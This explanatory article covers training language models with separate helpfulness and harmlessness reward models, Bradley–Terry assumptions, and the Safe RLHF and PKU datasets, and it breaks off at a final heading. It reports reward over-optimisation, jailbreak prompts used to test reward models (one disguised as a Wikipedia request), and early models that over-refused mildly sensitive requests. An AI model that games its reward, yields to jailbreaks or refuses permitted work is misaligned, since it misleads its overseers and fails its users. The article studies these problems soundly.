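# Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in language model alignment

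## Background: training on comparisons, and where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Developers of chat assistants usually tune a language model on human judgments before releasing it. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that people chose. The usual version of this method assumes that a single hidden score can capture how good a response is. But a response can be complete yet dangerous, or safe but of no use to the person asking. Some researchers have therefore tried learning separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and combining them later.

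### From human choices to a trained model

The older of the two main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep neural networks for simulated robots and Atari games, but not yet for text. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models. They asked people to choose among outputs because, in early experiments, people had trouble scoring each one consistently.

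By 2022 the process had a settled form, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe clearly in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn GPT-3, a general text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses written by about 40 contractors. This starting model is already a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

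Next, the model wrote between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs.

The team then used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of text. Training widens the gap between the score of the response that the contractor preferred and the score of the other one, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that a bigger gap means a more predictable choice. Because only gaps matter, adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a zero from an ordinary reward model has no meaning of its own. This let Ouyang and colleagues shift the scale so that the contractors' own example responses averaged zero.

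In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If that were all, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

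Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward model's score, and π and π_start the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model give to the response. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is usually called the KL penalty.

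According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and keeps them in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. The second effect is the important one here, and there is good evidence that the scores can stop being valid when the penalty is too weak. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and had people compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences.

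It is less clear how large the penalty must be. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.001. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary. They still found over-optimisation. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. The two models scored the policy similarly for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other model did.

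Direct preference optimization, or DPO, shortens all this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the best possible policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

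$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and train the policy directly to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the starting model. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as the longer procedure or better. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys the many variants that followed, including one that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response and another that drops the starting model from the formula. DPO still assumes one score per response, though the score is now implicit in the policy's probabilities.

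### Two goals and one score

The practice of pairing helpfulness with harmlessness comes largely from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an aligned assistant is "helpful, honest, and harmless", a phrase they chose partly because it is easy to remember. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and steers an ill-informed request towards a better one. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. Askell and colleagues expected these aims to conflict at times, most clearly when a user wants help with something that would hurt other people, and they expected the best behaviour to be a compromise. They also noted that people and cultures differ on what counts as harmful,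 and they held whoever deploys the system responsible for the definition.

When each response gets a single score, someone has to decide how to resolve such conflicts before the training data exist. Ouyang and colleagues instructed contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The team said that the second ordering was the one it cared about, and that building it into training would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later.

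Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one version of their interface, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and picked the more *harmful* response. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Workers could also say how strong each preference was, and the team discarded the weakest ones. The team then combined the two datasets, reversing the red-team choices so that the less harmful response counted as the better one, and trained a single reward model that gave one score for both goals.

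Before settling on a mixture, the team measured how much the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflict. It trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in every mixture. It then checked how often each model preferred the same response as the crowdworkers on comparisons held back from training. Random guessing would be right half the time, but models trained on only one goal scored far below that on the other. A model that had learned nothing about the other goal would have scored near 50%, so these models must have learned a rule from one set of comparisons that was systematically wrong on the other.

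This is a harsh test, though, because the red-team prompts came from people trying to extract something harmful, and on such prompts the response that does more of what the user asked will often be the worse one. The result shows how sharp the conflict is where it occurs, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary use.

Larger reward models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness much better. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept all the data and multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by a factor between 1 and 10. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest. The larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both may first classify the request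 and then score the response accordingly, and that large models are better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If so, a single score can serve two goals quite well, as long as the prompt makes clear which goal applies. They also found that adding a different goal did not cause the same conflict, since large reward models trained on a mixture of this data and comparisons of summaries did equally well on both.

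The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness reappeared when Bai and colleagues trained policies. Early versions gave exaggerated responses to even mildly sensitive prompts, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed any displeasure. The team attributed this to over-optimising harmlessness and under-optimising helpfulness. A flat "I can't answer that" scores very well on a red-team prompt and is much easier to learn than being useful. The data collection method made the problem worse. Workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but almost never included a good response to a bad request. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with the request and perhaps talking the person out of it. As a partial fix, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts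 in reinforcement learning.

Even so, when crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only for helpfulness to models trained for both goals. Bai and colleagues attributed part of that gap to how they collected their data. They concluded that the tension is real, though it shrinks as reward models grow, and that caution may reduce performance somewhat. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and dates from 2022, so the percentages are now out of date. The refusal problem depends less on model size, because it comes from which responses the score rewards.

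### A locked house, and some vocabulary

The awkward prompts are the ones that belong clearly to neither pile. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked house. The user may have lost the keys, or may be a burglar. Here are three possible responses, with illustrative scores from two separate models:

| Response | Content | Reward (helpfulness) | Cost (harmfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full instructions for getting past the lock | 4 | 3 |
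| B | A partial, careful answer: try the other doors, call the landlord or a locksmith | 2 | −1 |
| C | A refusal | 0 | −2 |

The cost column follows the convention in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), where a higher cost is worse and zero separates safe from unsafe. A is therefore unsafe, while B and C are safe, C by the wider margin. Zero is not a threshold in the reward column.

One response *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of the three responses dominates another, because each step from A to B to C gives up some helpfulness and gains some safety. But B would dominate a fourth response with reward 1 and cost 0, since B has a higher reward and a lower cost. Nobody who cares about these two objectives, in whatever proportion, would have a reason to prefer the fourth response. The *Pareto front* is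 the set of options that nothing else dominates, here A, B and C. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the front over whole policies, each placed by the value it achieves on each objective. The example here uses single responses to keep the arithmetic simple.

Researchers often compare fronts by their *hypervolume*, which *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines as the volume of the region that a set of points dominates, measured from a reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. A reference point with a reward of −1 and a cost of 4 is worse than all three responses on both objectives. Measured from there, A dominates a rectangle 5 wide and 1 high, B one that is 3 by 5, and C one that is 1 by 6. The rectangles overlap, and together they cover an area of 18. Without B the area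 falls to 10, so B contributes 8, while A contributes only 2. The results depend heavily on the reference point. If its cost is 10 instead, the total area is 48, and A, the unsafe response, contributes 14 while B still contributes 8.

The front does not determine which response is best. Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the scores have to be combined into one, a step called *scalarisation*. The simplest version multiplies the cost by a trade-off weight and subtracts the result from the reward. With a weight of 1, A gets 4 − 3 = 1, B gets 2 + 1 = 3 and C gets 0 + 2 = 2, so B wins. With a weight of 0.25, A wins with 3.25. With a weight of 3, C, the refusal, wins with 6, just ahead of B's 5. The trade-off weight encodes somebody's preferences, which is clearer from the combining function's other name, "user utility function", used in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning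 via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023).

Methods that learn separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness differ mainly in where the trade-off between them is set. There are four common approaches. The first combines the two scores into one number using a fixed formula that developers choose before training. The second maximises the helpfulness reward while keeping the harm cost under a limit. It balances the two with a Lagrange multiplier, a trade-off weight that automatically rises during training when the limit is broken and falls when it is met. The third, parameter interpolation, trains a separate model for each goal and then averages the models' parameters. The fourth leaves the trade-off weight open during training so that a developer or user can set it afterwards.

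## The Bradley–Terry assumption: one score behind every comparison

All four approaches learn from comparisons, and most of them turn those comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its classic use is ranking sports teams from the results of their matches. In language model training, the "teams" are responses. Each response has a latent score *r*, a number that nobody observes, and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

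$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The logistic function σ turns a gap of any size into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. In the locked-house example, the full instructions (A), the careful partial answer (B) and the refusal (C) had helpfulness scores of 4, 2 and 0. So annotators judging helpfulness should prefer A to B 88% of the time and A to C 98%.

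### Where the formula comes from, and how training uses it

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions the formula requires in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a true, fixed value. An annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair. The probability that the annotator picks the first response is then σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂). A normal distribution instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a very similar curve.

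In this derivation, the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula follows if the values are fixed and the comparison is random. So the formula can describe disagreement among annotators or one annotator's indecision equally well.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of this loss over all comparisons, where *w* marks the response that the annotator chose and *l* the one that lost:

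$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the current gap between A and B is 2. If an annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.13, and if they choose B, it is 2.13. Each comparison pushes the gap in favor of the chosen response, with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave that choice. This is 0.12 for the expected choice, A, and 0.88 for the surprising one, B. If 88 annotators out of 100 choose A, the two sides balance (88 × 0.12 = 12 × 0.88) and the gap stays at about 2. If all 100 choose A, every comparison pushes the gap up and the best gap is infinite, so developers need a penalty on large scores or some other way to limit them.

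The loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, and annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. The comparisons therefore contain no information about whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another. A neural network's scores look comparable across prompts, but how they compare depends on how the network generalises. Comparing responses to different prompts would give the prompts a common zero point. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason, which is that the gaps tend to be wider, so annotators make fewer mistakes.

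The unit of the score also depends on the annotators. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that annotators pick the higher-scoring response, whatever they are judging. If annotators become more consistent, the gaps between the same responses widen. A reward model and a cost model fitted to different judgments therefore have different units, so a trade-off weight of 1 between them is not inherently neutral.

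### What the formula builds in

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response one score, so any two responses are either ranked or exactly equal. It cannot represent a pair that an annotator cannot rank but would not call equal.

The formula also forces choices to be consistent across pairs. The relevant condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If people prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, then they must prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

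$$P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\; P(B \succ C)\}$$

Bradley–Terry scores satisfy this because the gaps between them add. They also satisfy a stricter condition, which is that the odds multiply. If A beats B and B beats C, each at odds of 7.4 to 1, then A must beat C at 55 to 1.

Under Bradley–Terry, a near-even split between two responses can only mean that their scores are nearly equal. But annotators may split evenly because they all find the responses equally good, or because half firmly prefer one and half firmly prefer the other. Slightly improving one response gives indifferent annotators a reason to choose it, but doesn't change the choices of those with firm preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap is zero in both cases, so an improvement worth half a point should raise the response's share from 50% to 62%.

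### Mixing two questions in one dataset

Suppose a developer pools judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness without recording which is which, and the annotators never make mistakes. For one prompt, they rank three responses, from best to worst, A, B, C on helpfulness and C, B, A on harmlessness. If each pair is compared equally often on both criteria, its judgments split evenly, so all three responses get the same fitted score and both rankings are lost. On this prompt, that score would give a policy trained with a KL penalty no incentive to move from its starting point.

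If 60% of the comparisons are now about helpfulness, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each 60% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. They predict 57% for A over B and 63% for A over C, but both actual rates are 60%. No scores can fit exactly, because if A beats B and B beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, the model implies that A beats C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

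The order of the scores is the more serious problem. The dangerous response now scores highest, and if the share of helpfulness comparisons drops to 40%, the refusal does. B cannot score highest at any mixture because it is in the middle on both goals, yet it was the best response when the separate scores were combined with a trade-off weight of 1. Choosing B over A gives up 2 points of helpfulness and avoids 4 points of harm, but an error-free choice does not record how much better the chosen response is.

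Annotators' mistakes help when they occur exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes, because the error rates then show how wide the gap is between two responses' scores. The last row below gives the result for an even mixture, with error rates computed from the rewards and costs in the locked-house table.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half helpfulness, half harmlessness, no errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
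| 60% helpfulness, 40% harmlessness, no errors | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Half and half, with Bradley–Terry errors | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

B now wins, but A, the dangerous response, scores slightly higher than the refusal, although reward minus cost puts the refusal ahead. In direct comparisons the refusal beats A by 50.6% to 49.4%. It would win by more if its larger advantage on harm counted in full, but annotators are already almost unanimous on both questions, so the extra advantage can add few votes. A still scores higher overall because it does slightly better than the refusal against B.

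### Hidden context and the Borda count

A response's fitted score thus depends on how it fares against everything else in the dataset. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*, such as the annotator's identity or the question the annotator was answering. They proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to data with hidden context ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that here amounts to a response's average win rate against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

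This is because the forces described above balance at the best fit, where each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

A more familiar standard would be the average utility across contexts, meaning how good a response is on average for the people or goals involved. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the two rankings agree if the hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Otherwise they can differ. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority need it badly. Mentioning the grant is better on average, but the Borda count favours leaving it out. The team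 also constructed a case in which most feedback agrees with the average utility on every pair, yet the fitted scores rank the responses differently, so majority voting does not fully explain the disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals a response's percentile among the alternatives, averaged over contexts. On harmlessness, the most harmful response in a set therefore gets the same low percentile whether it is rude or catastrophic, which is a poor property for a safety score. But they add that a method that gives extreme preferences their full weight can end up serving whoever holds the most extreme ones. As in other uses of the Borda count, annotators can also benefit from misreporting their preferences.

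They then tested the idea on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. To test the models, they paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons on which it scored the annotators' preferred response higher.

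| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a distribution of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. Bai and colleagues had suggested that a large model can handle both goals by identifying the kind of request. Jailbreaks target this ability; for example, one test prompt disguises a question as a request for a Wikipedia article, so it looks like an ordinary writing task.

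The last row shows the team's own remedy. Their model outputs a range of possible scores for each response, and the range is wide where the preference data conflict. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of that range penalises any response that would score badly under some part of the data. This roughly halved the jailbreak rate and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. A second version, which assumes the scores follow a bell curve, reduced the jailbreak rate only to 20.3%. These figures describe how reward models score prepared responses, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

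Siththaranjan and colleagues mention a more direct solution of training separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combining them. This requires knowing which question each annotator was answering. The developers of this dataset knew because they had asked the questions.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons that carry no information about the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for annotators who never err, and the newer result covers any model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with the score gap.

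Two populations can produce the same win rate even when they differ on which response is better on average. In one population, everyone prefers response 1 by a score gap of 0.21. In another, 80% prefer response 1 by 0.8, and 20% prefer response 2 by 6. Response 1 wins about 55% of the comparisons in both, but in the second population its average score is 0.56 lower than response 2's. More data would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two populations.

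The proof also covers DPO, which fits the same formula. Shirali and colleagues found that the resulting order also depends on which responses are in the dataset, however large it is. In one of their examples, one group rates three responses 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group rates them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, but raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% switches DPO's preference from the second response to the first. The team also estimated rewards for each political group on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136.

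Pooled scores can still be right most of the time despite the impossibility proof, at least when users disagree about something as simple as length. Shirali and colleagues relabelled real chatbot data with three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the true average in 89.6% of test cases. With labels from all three types and a loss designed for them, agreement rose to 93.9%. For DPO, the same change raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%.

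The proof suggests what data to collect. Even knowing that the same person made two of the judgments allows a partial correction. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairs alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. If every type of user judges every pair, the average becomes learnable, but with more than three types, any DPO-style loss guaranteed to find the right policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to train a reward model for each type and average the results. With helpfulness and harmlessness, the "type" is the question on the annotator's screen, which is easy to record. Separate models do not address hidden differences among people answering the same question.

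### Several orderings, and cycles

Pooling can also break strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the refusal in the locked-house example is insulting, so harmlessness now ranks B first, C second and A last. If 60% of comparisons are judged on helpfulness and there are no errors, A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C every time, but A does so only 60% of the time. Pooling three criteria can even produce cycles. If a third of the judgments rank A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

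In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such violations in the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared 50 items in every possible pair on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is bigger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. On every task, every model produced more violations than the team estimated would result from random noise around a single ordering. The excess remained when they held the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

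The violations were often small. The shortfall in win rate, averaged over triples of items, ranged from almost nothing to about 9 percentage points. Violations also appeared on questions with a correct answer, such as city sizes, where patchy knowledge is a more likely explanation than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers seemed to reflect two incompatible estimates of Denver's size.

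Chawla and colleagues proposed a model that mixes several Bradley–Terry orderings and draws one at random for each comparison. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. They caution that errors correlated across comparisons could produce similar patterns.

The transitivity tests covered only language models, but the team also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The mixture found three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the comparisons, ranks children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. Another, with 26%, is nearly the reverse and ranks law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives high. The third, with the remaining 15%, is unlike the first and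 hard to describe. Because the mixture assigns orderings to comparisons and not to people, it doesn't show whether different groups of people hold these views or the same people switch between them. Either way, a single score would average two conflicting moral views, much as the pooled score above averaged helpfulness and harmlessness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gave up on ranking instead of mixing several rankings. They replaced each response's score with a vector. In the simplest version, each vector is an arrow from the origin of a plane, and one response beats another if the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. Three evenly spaced arrows then form a cycle. If the arrows' tips all lie on one straight line that misses the origin, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With enough dimensions, the method can represent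 any pattern of pairwise preferences.

On artificial datasets full of cycles, built from ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following, this general preference model got 100% of comparisons right. A Bradley–Terry model got between 50% and 63%, and no ranking can get more than two out of three comparisons right in a three-way cycle. The advantage was smaller on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that uses more ordinary data. There, the average score rose from 74.9% with Bradley–Terry to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On the safety part of the test, the versions with the best averages scored slightly lower than Bradley–Terry, at 85.3% against 85.7% for the smaller model and 91.1% against 91.5% for the larger one.

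Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on both kinds of model. Policies trained on the general model usually had a higher win rate against GPT-4-turbo, but they also gave longer responses. For example, after three rounds with their own training method and the smaller preference models, the win rate was 48.3% with the general model and 44.2% with Bradley–Terry. After correcting for length, it was 37.7% with the general model and 42.2% with Bradley–Terry. A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, but these results are weak evidence that cycles are what limits reward models.

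### The case for a single score

Assuming a single score for each response has a statistical advantage that alternative methods partly lose. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate this with *K* responses and the same number of annotations for every pair. A method that treats each pair separately uses only direct comparisons between responses A and B to estimate which is preferred, while a method that assumes scores also uses their comparisons with every other response. If such scores exist, the pair-by-pair method has a larger guaranteed limit on its worst error, by a factor that grows like √*K*. At 95% confidence, their formulas give a factor of just under 2 for 10 responses and about 6 for 100.

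The argument is limited because it compares guarantees, not actual errors, and replaces Bradley–Terry with a simpler formula in which the win rate rises linearly with the score gap. It also does not apply directly to the vectors of Zhang and colleagues, which share information across pairs too. Still, real preference data are so sparse that it is hard to do without such pooling. Sun and colleagues contrast these data with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, with each chatbot appearing in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come almost entirely from its resemblance to other responses. Sun and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions, a neural network trained this way recovers the true score gaps as data accumulate.

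They also offer a defence that does not require the Bradley–Terry formula to be right. A reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to put them in the right order. Its scores can be stretched or squeezed in any way that preserves that order, and its predicted probabilities can be wrong. They show that a model which agrees with annotators often enough will also mostly agree with the true order, provided that annotators are right more often than wrong and make fewer mistakes when the gap between two responses is wide. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison can therefore also serve as a reward model.

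This is a good answer to complaints about the exact shape of the curve, but it doesn't resolve the mixing problem, because it assumes there is one true order for annotators to identify. It also fails once two scores have to be combined. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C helpfulness scores of 4, 0.5 and 0 instead of 4, 2 and 0. The order is still correct, but with the same costs as before and a trade-off weight of 1, the totals are now 1, 1.5 and 2, so the refusal (C) wins instead of the careful answer (B).

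## Two questions to annotators, two models: how the reward and cost models are built

Developers can ask annotators separately which response in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmless, so that it is clear which question each answer addresses. Dai and colleagues did this for Safe RLHF, then trained one model on each set of answers. They followed a scheme that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had developed for *BeaverTails*, a dataset from an overlapping team at Peking University.

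### What annotators judge

Annotation has two stages. First, an annotator reads a prompt and one response, and checks the exchange against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about law or safety. The exchange counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Because the annotator judges the whole exchange, a dangerous question with a good answer can be safe. Replying "I agree!" to a bigoted remark is unsafe, even though the reply contains no offensive words.

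In the second stage, an annotator sees several responses to the same prompt, along with their safety labels, and ranks them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For helpfulness, annotators are told that law and morality are irrelevant and that "what is important is to get the job done". If a user asks for a plan to commit a crime, the more detailed and workable plan counts as more helpful. For harmlessness, every safe response must rank above every unsafe one. Among safe responses, one that offers advice, facts or legal guidance ranks above a bare refusal.

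This preference for advice could change the locked-house example, where the refusal (C) had a cost of −2 and the careful partial answer (B) had a cost of −1. Annotators following these instructions might well rank B as safer because it sends the user to a landlord or a locksmith. B would then be better than C on both scores, and no trade-off weight would favor the refusal. Bai and colleagues had struggled with models that refused too readily, and this instruction counters that problem before training begins.

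Ji and colleagues first had annotators judge safety and produce both rankings in one pass. The annotators and researchers disagreed so often about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Their disagreements included whether an incorrect answer is harmful and how an assistant should handle gun control. The researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks. Splitting the safety judgment into 14 simpler ones raised agreement by about 15%, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

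The 70 annotators had also passed a test by matching the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The labels therefore largely reflect how well annotators learned one team's standard. That suits a developer with a written policy, but the labels are little evidence of what the public considers harmful.

### Agreement with two questions and with one

To test whether separate questions help, Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference for each pair of responses from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the data and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

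One would expect this if the overall question makes each annotator decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Two people can agree that one response is both more useful and more dangerous than another, and still disagree about which is better.

The advantage of separate questions is modest and may not be stable. In the larger version of BeaverTails, with 361,903 comparisons, agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for the overall question in Dai and colleagues' test. The data differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but separate questions don't guarantee agreement near 69%.

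Some of the agreement on harmlessness also comes from the rule that a response labeled safe ranks above one labeled unsafe. About 15% of the first-round pairs in Safe RLHF had one response of each kind. If annotators always followed the rule on those pairs, they agreed on only about 60% of the rest.

In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time, much more often than they agreed on rankings. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement on either. People seem to find it easier to say whether a response is unsafe than to say which of two responses is worse.

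### PKU-SafeRLHF: both kinds of label on the same responses

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor dataset that makes the two approaches easier to compare. It has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 prompt–response pairs with safety labels, which now cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A minor harm is one that people can deal with themselves, a moderate one needs a government or professional agency, and a severe one needs national or international resources.

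The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons with two kinds of preference label. The dual-preference labels rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The single-preference labels record one overall choice, for which the annotator weighs the two qualities against each other. Since both kinds cover the same responses, researchers can change the question annotators answer without changing the text they judge.

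The 28 annotators worked with GPT-4, which proposed a safety label and explained its reasoning before the annotator decided. Annotators agreed with researchers 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4 82.3% of the time. The second figure is hard to interpret because the annotators had already seen GPT-4's answer. A mistake shared by both would also count as agreement.

Ji and colleagues then trained three versions of Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, on each kind of label. The table shows how often each trained model beat the version it started from.

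| Starting model | Single-preference: helpfulness / harmlessness | Dual-preference: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

The dual-preference models did better in every case, though for Alpaca 1 the difference in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. But the team trained the single-preference models with ordinary RLHF and the dual-preference models with Safe RLHF's constrained training, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking two questions.

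### A cost with a meaningful zero

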